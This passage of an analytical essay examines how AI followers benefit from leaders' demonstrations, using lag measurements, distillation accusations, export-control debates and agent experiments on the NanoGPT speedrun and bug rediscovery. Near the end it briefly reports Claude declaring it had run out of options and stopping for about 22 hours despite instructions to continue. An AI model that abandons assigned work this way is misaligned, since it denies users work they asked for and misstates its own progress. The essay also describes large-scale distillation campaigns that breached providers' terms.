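For tree search, DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into marked steps, used a scoring model to guide the search, and then trained both models on the results. It hoped to repeat this until both were much better, as DeepMind had done with AlphaGo. But a Go player chooses from at most a few hundred moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each step, which sometimes led the model to settle on a mediocre solution. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a scoring model that could judge small steps well, and this limited the quality of the search.

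We can't blame all of this on rumours about o1. Guo and colleagues say only that the failures came early in the project, and DeepSeek had already studied step-by-step rewards in its DeepSeekMath paper of February 2024. AlphaGo's success was also reason enough to try tree search.

Moonshot treated leaving out tree search and process reward models as an advantage. *Kimi k1.5* reports that the simpler system performed strongly without them. Because the model's long chain of thought took the place of a search, Moonshot also avoided running many branches in parallel whenever someone used the model.

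OpenAI has not published o1's full method, but in December 2024 Nat McAleese, one of its researchers, described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning. That suggests o1 ran no separate tree search when answering, but OpenAI could still have used step rewards in training. Guo and colleagues also warn that their failures don't show that these methods can't work. *DeepSearch* (2025) has since built Monte Carlo tree search into reinforcement learning, comparing unfinished paths across the whole tree to decide which to extend. Researchers were still proposing tree-based training in September 2026, as in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026).

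The damage seems to have been limited because o1's results were real. A group whose tree search failed after September 2024 had no reason to think that reasoning models were impossible, so it could try another method. A year earlier, when groups had only the Q* reports to go on, the same failures might have ended the project.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

A follower can also misread a genuine public result. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules and goals of small interactive games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one test set-up and 99.9% with another.

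The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The foundation's Standard harness treats every company's model the same way, so the foundation uses Astra's score on it, 62.7%, for comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use features its developer designed, in this case OpenAI's tools for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long game. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, which is true only of the higher score, from the Provider Adapter harness.

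The two scores are existence proofs of different things. The 99.9% shows that a model combined with suitable software can solve almost the whole test, while the 62.7% is better evidence of what Astra can do without OpenAI's software. A rival that saw only the lower score would underestimate what was already possible, and one that saw only the higher score might try to close the gap by training a much larger model, even though better context management could provide much of the improvement. Someone who compared the two scores without noticing the change of harness might think Astra had improved by 37 points in a day.

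A follower that sees both scores learns more than it could from either one, because the difference points to a particular part of the system. The follower can then rule out a few hypotheses without OpenAI having to publish the details of its method.

### Why firms keep quiet about dead ends

If OpenAI tried tree search and gave it up, it had good reason not to correct the rumours. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models this incentive. Two firms begin on a risky line of research that may lead to a large prize or to nothing. A safe line offers a smaller but certain prize, and the first firm to finish either line takes its prize. When a firm finds that the risky line is a dead end, it switches to the safe line without telling its rival. The rival keeps working on the risky line, so the firm has the safe line to itself for longer.

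In an example based on the drug industry, Akcigit and Liu find that firms hide their dead ends even when the safe line of research would bring in only one dollar more than it costs. Hiding them costs the two firms $19.3 million, or 12% of what they could have earned together. With a more valuable safe line, the firms together spend 14.9 years of research on the risky line for each successful drug, compared with 11 if they shared their failures. Hiding failures raises the cost per drug from $382 million to $499 million.

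A firm can also give up too early because its rival is silent. In the drug example, both firms start with a 17% belief that the risky line is good. A dead end takes as long to discover as a success, so a firm learns nothing from its own lack of results. But if its rival announces nothing either, the firm increasingly suspects that the rival has found a dead end and moved on. After 36 months, the slower firm's belief that the risky line is good has fallen below 6%, and the firm switches to the safe line, even though its rival may have found nothing. Akcigit and Liu call this early switching.

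Some researchers mislead their rivals on purpose. Akcigit and Liu give the example of Andrew Wiles, who worked in secret for eight years on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He published one of his old papers every six months so that his colleagues wouldn't guess what he was doing.

Akcigit and Liu suggest that a third party could pay firms to report their dead ends. In the one-dollar case, paying 50 cents to the slower firm and 20 cents to the faster one would be enough. They don't claim that the scheme is practical, and it works only if firms can prove that a line of research has failed. In Kocourek's model, by contrast, firms can prove that they have made a breakthrough but not that they haven't.

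AI companies differ from these firms because several of them can profit from the same capability. DeepSeek also described its failures openly, which the model would not predict. But by then it had a working method and was giving away R1's parameters, so it had less to lose from helping others than a firm still trying to develop one.

In AI, even an honest report of failure can be wrong. If DeepSeek had stopped after its early failures with small models and reported that reinforcement learning was a dead end, other developers might have abandoned the method DeepSeek later used to train R1.

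## How far behind followers are, and what they still pay for

By 2026, several institutes were regularly measuring how far AI followers trail the leaders. Most of them track Chinese models or open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These groups overlap because Chinese companies now make most of the best open-weight models. The measured lags are short, usually between three and eight months. A short lag doesn't show that following is cheap, because the follower may have spent heavily to keep up.

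### Lags of three to eight months

On Epoch AI's composite index of model performance, the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at four months. For each day in that later period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. To account for uncertainty, it recalculated the index many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This generous rule shortened the measured lag, which would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher score.

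The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. The same test results therefore give a lag of four, six or seven months, depending on the method.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models can attack computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that two recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models from most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but in a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. In October,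 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

Developers' own tests tend to give shorter lags. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model of April 2026 was level with American models about two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on benchmarks it had selected in advance, some of them private, and found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026). On a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on a private programming test they scored 44% and 78%. DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 trailed the leaders by about three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

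*How far behind are open models?* also compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap it finds on private tests may be somewhat too large, because some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse.

| Measured by | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
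| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, spring 2026 | About 8 |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models on hacking tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) instead reports that the best Chinese models are within about 3% of their American rivals. This figure measures performance rather than time, and on a test that most leading models nearly pass, a few points can represent many months of work.

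### Counting from the release date

Most of these lags run from one public release to another, but developers finish their models earlier. To compare the dates on which two models were ready, we have to correct for how long each company waited:

gap between finishing dates = lag between releases + leader's wait − follower's wait

If the leader holds its model for four months before release and the follower holds its own for two, models released seven months apart were finished nine months apart. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that this effect adds about two months to the gap for Chinese models, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. Some closed models are never released, so the comparison misses them. Holding times can also make the gap shorter than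 the release dates suggest, as when DeepMind kept Gopher, its answer to GPT-3, unpublished for a year.

The public date is the wrong starting point for measuring how far ahead the leader is, but it is still the right one for studying how followers respond to a demonstration, since they can't respond to a model they haven't heard of.

These lags also measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. That time could be longer if the follower is short of chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

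### Experiments that followers still run

There is direct testimony that demonstrations influence what followers work on. Jiang Daxin, founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun, said that OpenAI doesn't share its methods, but that when it releases something, "it proves the approach works". An unnamed source in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. Neither remark is about how much the work then cost.

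Epoch AI doubted in an April 2026 essay that copying makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because MiniMax and Zhipu AI still experiment so much. It also cited a study of ordinary firms in which a 10% rise in research spending by others working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by only 2 to 3%. Epoch AI acknowledged that market value is a poor stand-in for compute.

The essay also argues that copying helps leaders as well as followers. Leaders read the academic literature and can study open models, and researchers move in both directions. If both sides become twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. This argument is stronger for published methods than for existence proofs. A leader learns nothing about feasibility from its own success, so when the same few companies are usually first to reach new capabilities, their demonstrations mainly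 help followers.

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10. The leader uses 60 units on experiments and 40 on its final training run. At best, the leader's success would make all the follower's experiments unnecessary. The follower could then put all 10 units into its final run, which would still be only a quarter the size of the leader's. The two runs would be the same size only if the leader used 90 units on experiments and the follower used none. A follower that uses more than half its compute on experiments, as MiniMax and Zhipu do, would have less than 5 units left for the run.

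Efficient methods can make up for some of the difference in size. But knowing that a capability is possible would cancel a tenfold gap on its own only in the extreme case where that knowledge removed 90% of the cost.

### Ninety per cent of the result for one per cent of the cost

Just after DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese software entrepreneur made the far more optimistic claim that followers can copy "90% of the results at just 1% of the cost". *China’s DeepSeek Proves Limited Resources Are No Barrier to Catching Up* (Liu and Cheng, 2025) quotes him without naming him or giving any figures to support the claim.

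The figures other people have given are mostly less dramatic:

- Kai-Fu Lee told Liu and Cheng that the training costs of his company, 01.AI, were 3% of OpenAI's.
- Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, gives $3 million for training 01.AI's Yi-Lightning model and an estimated $80 to $100 million for GPT-4, which also comes to 3 or 4%.
- An investor quoted by Tangermann, in *AI Companies Tremble as They Realize It’s Easy for Competitors to Steal*, asked whether leading was worthwhile if it cost eight times as much as following fast. That would put the follower's cost at 12.5%.
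- Meta's compute bill for copying GPT-3 was about an eighth of OpenAI's, mostly because of better chips.

Some of these figures leave out the cost of finding a method that works. A technical executive at another Chinese company told Liu and Cheng that preliminary experiments and data preparation could easily double the published cost of training DeepSeek's V3. Some projects, such as Alpaca and s1, cost well below 1%, but each began with a model that someone else had paid to train.

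It is also unclear what 90% of a result means. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. According to scores collected by Epoch AI, the small model reached 95% of R1's score on a set of maths problems but only 69% of its score on hard science questions. It was not a 1% copy either. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on about 18 trillion tokens, so this one took roughly

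6 × 7 billion × 18 trillion = 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP

or about a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1.

### How much cheaper it gets to wait

The entrepreneur's 1% is more plausible for a follower that arrives late. Hampton cites an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI and MIT that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level halved every eight to nine months from 2012 to 2023, which is a 2.5- to 2.8-fold fall each year. The table compares a threefold fall with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate of 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025.

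| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after 7 months | After 19 months | Time until 1% is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 53% | 18% | 4.2 years |
| 16-fold | 20% | 1.2% | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 9% | 0.2% | 13.5 months |

Yi-Lightning came out about 19 months after GPT-4, at a reported 3 or 4% of the cost. That lies between the values implied by a threefold and a 16-fold yearly fall in the compute required, so it needs no special explanation, although part of the saving came from chips becoming cheaper to use. A model seven months behind the leader, like the average Chinese model, could be expected to need between 9 and 53% of the leader's compute, well above 1%.

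Published designs, better training data, distillation and engineering also contributed to these falls, and nobody has separated out the contribution of demonstrations. The leader can use most of the same improvements. Brundage writes in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* that such savings eventually benefited the companies with the most compute, and that OpenAI's prices to developers fell by more than 90%.

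### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

Followers could also query the leaders' models directly. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of trying to distill its Claude models through more than 24,000 accounts and over 16 million exchanges. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said this breached their terms of service, which are contracts.

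ChinaTalk attributes about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, which focused on programming by AI agents. In September, Anthropic reported a much larger campaign in which five Chinese firms had collected over 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in July. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned the company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven, he reportedly did so to avoid trouble with the White House and because he thought distillation could keep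 closing the gap with Claude but would hardly ever take ByteDance past it.

Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses and wants Congress to outlaw distillation on this scale, so it has an interest in making the practice look important. The number of messages also doesn't measure how much a model improved. But the quantities are large enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax's exchanges could have yielded 100 billion tokens, while DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. Epoch AI also says a follower would probably still have to run its own reinforcement learning for its model to reason well across many kinds of task.

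ChinaTalk describes an attempt by the think tank IFP to estimate this in months. IFP starts from an estimate that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

Trends in compute and efficiency imply almost the same 13-month lag. If leading developers use four to five times as much compute each year, and a given result takes a third as much compute as it did the year before, their effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year. A rival with equally efficient methods and a sixteenth of the compute would then be where the leaders were 12 or 13 months earlier.

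The measured lag is about seven months, so roughly six months need explaining, and IFP's figure for distillation accounts for all six. Existence proofs could still help, because my calculation, like any similar one, assumes that the rival already has equally efficient methods, and a company that had seen no demonstrations might not have them.

New restrictions may soon help separate the two effects. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect extraction, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Chinese developers can still see what the newest American models do, but they can copy less of the output. If their lag stays the same over the next year, distillation probably mattered less than IFP thinks. A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because the US government announced further limits on chip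 sales to China on 16 November 2026. Developers may also find ways around the new safeguards.

### The argument over chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and how well this works depends partly on how much computing a demonstration saves followers. If it spares them some search but they still need all the computing to build the system, they still need the chips. If most of the computing goes to failed experiments, a follower that can skip them needs far fewer chips, and the controls hold it back less.

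Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for the chip export controls in January 2025, soon after R1 came out. Tangermann quotes him as calling DeepSeek's model an "expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Amodei argued that companies spend their savings from efficiency on training better models, so the side with more chips stays ahead. He also argued that several companies could build reasoning models only because the reinforcement learning was still cheap, and that this would soon change.

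He was right about the spending. According to Hindustan Times, American firms now use more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. But Chinese developers were still only about seven months behind in 2026, so the higher cost has not yet stopped them from competing. Distillation may be the reason, since it gives them some of the capabilities the leaders developed through reinforcement learning.

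Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, agreed that followers usually match a new result within months and for much less money. He attributed the lower cost to techniques that researchers around the world had published, not to knowing that the result was possible. He still thought chip controls were more important than ever, because more compute produces better models and reasoning models need a lot of it each time someone uses them. He expected the controls to affect how good Chinese models were and how many people could use them, but not to give the United States a monopoly.

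The entrepreneur who gave the 1% figure, however, told Liu and Cheng that although China could hardly build a cluster of a million chips, following would keep it from lagging too far behind. In 2026 Anthropic argued against this kind of optimism, saying that compute does limit Chinese laboratories and that they have stayed close through loopholes in the controls and distillation. It claims that closing off both might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That forecast implies that existence proofs help followers little, since Chinese developers would be that far behind while still seeing what American models could do.

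Companies need chips for failed experiments as well as for execution, which complicates the dispute. In the ten-approach example, suppose each test is a full training run that takes 20 units of compute. A company with 80 units can't be sure of finding the one approach that works, since that might take all ten runs and 200 units. If a demonstration lets the company narrow the list to four, it has enough compute to test them all.

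Controls may therefore make demonstrations more valuable to the restricted companies. Jiang told Caixin that OpenAI can explore several technical routes at once, while Chinese companies can't take that risk and have to follow.

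## Controlled experiments on hints and known results

Researchers can give a language model the same task many times and change only what they tell it, since the model can start each run with no memory of the others. Historical cases don't allow this comparison, because no follower carried out the same project both with and without a piece of information.

### Nineteen records for training a small model

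*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) takes its task from AI research. The task is based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under three minutes over 21 records.

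Zhao and colleagues gave AI agents the code for one record and had them try to reach the speed of the next. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it edit a program, run it and try again. One record came only from a software upgrade, so they left it out, which gave them 19 tasks. Some agents got no hint. Others got one or more of these:

- pseudocode, which sets out the changed steps in a form close to a program
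- a description of the changes in ordinary prose
- a short paper about the changes

The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

(old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time)

If the old record took ten minutes and the new one eight, an agent that cut the time to nine would score 50%. Zhao and colleagues tested four models with five search methods and six combinations of hints, three times on each task, for a total of 6,840 runs. The table gives average scores in per cent, and each range covers the five search methods.

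| Hints | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 20 | Under 20 | Under 20 | Under 20 |
| Pseudocode | 40–43 | 7–20 | 13–23 | 5–18 |
| Description | 16–26 | 6–10 | 9–19 | 3–14 |
| Short paper | 12–25 | 9–20 | 15–24 | 6–34 |
| Pseudocode and description | 27–38 | 20–28 | 12–24 | 9–30 |
| All three | 24–46 | 24–41 | 14–26 | 10–31 |

OpenAI's o3-mini gained the most from a single hint, more than doubling its score with pseudocode. Adding prose to the pseudocode usually lowered its score. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with one hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model tried to make the complicated changes in the hint and produced code that didn't work. It did much better with all three hints together.

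More information did not reliably help, even when it was correct. One record relied on FlexAttention, a software module that may have been too recent to appear in the training data of R1 and o3-mini. When Zhao and colleagues gave the models instructions and examples for it, R1's score on that task fell from 9% to 7% and o3-mini's fell from 10% to 6%. The ladder of information ranks kinds of help by how much they could save a follower, but a follower that can't use the help may lose time on it.

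Even the best agent, given every hint, recovered less than half of the human speed-up. It did worse when it had to build on its own work. Starting from the first human record, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the next speed-up. Continuing from its own code, it recovered about 20% of the second speed-up and none of the third. A real follower usually has to build on its own work too, because it has its own imperfect copy to improve rather than the leader's original.

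The rise from under 20% to over 40% for o3-mini measures the value of knowing the method, which corresponds to pruning in the ten-approach example, rather than the value of an existence proof. Zhao and colleagues asked the agents without hints to make the code faster too, which already implies that somebody thinks it can be done. Every agent also had the same fixed budget of attempts, so one that doubted it could succeed couldn't save money by stopping early. The rise may understate the value of knowing the method, because the models may have seen some of the records in their training data, which would help the agents without hints most.

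### Agents that know a better method exists

The models in that study date from early 2025. *NanoGPT-Bench*, a newer test, measures how much of five months of human progress on the speedrun an agent can recover with a fixed amount of compute. In May 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) listed a best score of 9.3%, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6. The agents in *NanoGPT-Bench* used most of their compute to adjust settings and rarely tried new algorithms.

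*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, tested AI agents on a version of the contest that counts training steps. Entrants may change only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the model's parameters) and a few related settings, and whoever reaches the target in the fewest steps wins. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, when the human baseline was 2,990. Both agents could read the methods human contestants were posting, and both built on them. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on its starting point.

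That looks like a large effect of knowing the method, but the comparison isn't clean. The novelty requirement ruled out good combinations of old ideas as well as copying, and later sessions started with notes from earlier ones.

The company then cut the agents off from the internet. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, they started from code that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry claimed 2,600. The agents knew that a better method existed but had to find it themselves, which is close to having a bare demonstration. The best result came from Claude Fable 5, which reached 2,726 steps after almost nine days and so closed

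(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 82%

of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36% and GPT-5.5 only 8%.

We can't tell how much of this came from knowing that a better method existed, because all the agents knew this. They also had plenty of other help. None of them produced a fundamentally new method, and the ideas that worked all resembled published ones, which were probably in the models' training data. But progress depended heavily on the model. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap and GPT-5.5 had closed 8%, though both had been told the same thing.

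According to Prime Intellect, most models found similar ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped a whole family of methods after one noisy result, or took a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique this way. The stronger models retried failed ideas after other parts of the program had changed.

The ten-approach example leaves out such false failures. If a working approach can fail its test, a team may go through the whole list without finding it. A team that knows there is an answer then has good reason to go through the list again, like Wiener's codebreaker.

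### Finding a bug after someone has said where it is

After Anthropic announced in 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software, several groups of security researchers tested whether weaker models could find the same flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the security company AISLE extracted the relevant code and showed it to small, cheap models, which recovered much of Anthropic's published analysis. AISLE said that this was not a test of finding bugs from scratch.

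The results varied a lot between models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports AISLE's claim that the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole published attack on the OpenBSD operating system in one run and proposed essentially the real fix. Qwen3 32B described the same code as robust. Another group, Vidoc, found that Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in all three of its runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

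Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a harder version, in which five models got the whole file instead of the relevant piece. Each model had eight tries at finding the OpenBSD flaw, and none gave a completely correct answer. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, naming the right function every time but only once as its main finding. So a model that can explain a flaw in a short extract may fail to find it in a whole file, which is itself a tiny part of an operating system.

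Anthropic's figures, quoted by a reader in the Hacker News discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* (posted by dominicq), give some idea of what knowing the flaw's location is worth. Anthropic ran Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD for a total of under $20,000, and the run that found this flaw cost under $50. Knowing in advance which run would succeed could have saved up to 99.75% of the money. That overstates the search cost of this one flaw, because the other runs turned up several dozen more findings. Still, search made up nearly all the cost here, and a good hint would have removed most of it.

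The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that AISLE had told the cheap models where to look and what kind of flaw to look for. AISLE replied to this sort of criticism with a program that works through a whole codebase. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the program repeatedly detected the main FreeBSD flaw Mythos had found, even with a model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, and that it also found new bugs, which were confirmed. The new bugs are better evidence because AISLE already knew about the FreeBSD flaw when it built the program. If AISLE's report is right, cheap models needed less help than the first test gave them.

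Semgrep told the models to "find the vulnerability in this file", which implies that there is one. A version that asked whether the file contained a vulnerability, with some clean files mixed in, would have shown whether this hint made any difference. The hint might even do harm by leading a model to report a flaw that doesn't exist.

### A patent race in the laboratory

People may react to a rival's progress as well as to information about the task. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had 94 people compete in pairs for real money in 470 races. In each round, both players chose how much to invest: nothing, one point at a cost of 0.2 units, or two points at a cost of 0.8. The first to reach 16 points won 20 units, and the loser got nothing but still had to pay for their investments. If both invested in a round, each received an extra point, which represented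 knowledge gained from the other. A player who invested nothing couldn't benefit from the rival's work. "Absorptive capacity" is the ability to benefit in this way, and R1, which had trouble with hints, is an example of a follower that lacked it.

In some races the players started tied, and in others one player started ahead. In theory, a player two or more points behind should give up, and the leader should then continue with low effort. The table shows average investment per round, by the player's position at the start of the round.

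| Position | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|
| Behind | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Ahead | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Level | 1.65 | 1.76 |

Followers invested least, as predicted, but many did not give up, partly because a player only one point behind can still catch up. The leaders also invested more than the minimum. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time, so the followers' persistence seldom led to a win. Other laboratory races have given different results. Kassab and Xie cite a 2002 experiment by Zizzo in which leaders did not invest more than followers.

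They also found that players invested 0.81 points more after a round with a spillover. In a second calculation that separates players by position, the difference is about 1.0 for followers, 0.5 for leaders and 0.3 for players who were level. They conclude that gaining knowledge from a rival encourages people to invest. I doubt the figures show this, because a spillover happens only when both players have just invested. Players who invested in the last round are probably inclined to invest in the next one, with or without an extra point.

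Everyone in these races knew that the goal was reachable, as in Kocourek's model, so seeing a rival ahead could discourage players but couldn't encourage them in the way Choi described. Experimenters could add doubt about whether the goal is reachable by making some races impossible to win and not telling players which.

### Telling a solver that an answer exists

In 1939 George Dantzig, a student at Berkeley, arrived late for a statistics lecture, mistook two unsolved problems on the blackboard for homework, and solved them. People tell the story to show how much it helps to believe that an answer exists. That belief may have helped Dantzig, but he was also an exceptional mathematician, and nobody knows whether he would have solved the problems if he had known they were unsolved.

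Most tests of language models can't show how much it helps to know that a problem is solvable, because exam problems all have answers and models already have that information. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), for example, gives models parts of correct solutions to AIME problems, with the final answer removed so that they can't copy it. This varies how much of the method a model has, but not whether it has the information that a solution exists.

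Open mathematical problems are more promising. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested models on conjectures picked at random from research papers, and a surprising number had been settled in later papers. In some responses, the model began by noting that the conjecture had been proved, but it did not always reproduce the known proof. This knowledge is an existence proof in a loose sense, but a model that remembers that a proof exists may also remember some of the proof.

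In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model listed 100 problems in geometry and analysis, including five it described as open although mathematicians had already solved them. It then estimated its chance of solving each problem and tried. It solved nine (10%) of the 87 that were clearly open, although it had given itself at least a 50% chance on every one. To be that confident, it must have thought each problem was at least 50% likely to be solvable. If models are generally this confident, telling them that somebody has solved a problem can't make them much more certain that it is solvable, and an experiment on them might find a smaller effect than one on cautious human researchers.

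None of these studies isolates the effect of knowing that a solution exists. An experiment could do so by using problems solved after a model's training data ended and cutting off the model's internet access. Some runs would get only the problem. Others would also get one true sentence saying that someone had settled it. A third group would also learn whether the answer was a proof or a counterexample. This is a hint about method, because a solver that had been dividing its time between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample could drop one of the searches. The second group would therefore have to be told that the problem "has been settled", since "has been proved" would reveal that the answer was a proof.

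These runs would have to be free to stop early, unlike those in the speedrunning benchmark. Language models do give up when they can. In Prime Intellect's experiment of May 2026, Claude repeatedly said it had run out of options and stopped, for about 22 hours in one session, despite instructions to keep going.

The experiment would also need problems with no solution, because knowing which problems are solvable saves compute that would otherwise be spent on the unsolvable ones. *MathConstraint* (2026) has puzzles of both kinds, which a program generates and checks. One family contains 20 solvable graph problems and 27 unsolvable ones. The experimenters would tell every run what share of the problems were solvable, and would truthfully tell some runs which problems had been solved. They could then compare the total compute each group spent per success, including compute spent on unsolvable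 problems.

The five wrongly listed conjectures would be suitable test problems, but five is far too few. If a model solves 10% of problems without the extra sentence, an experiment would need about 200 problems in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 20%, and nearly 700 for the same chance of detecting a rise to 15%.
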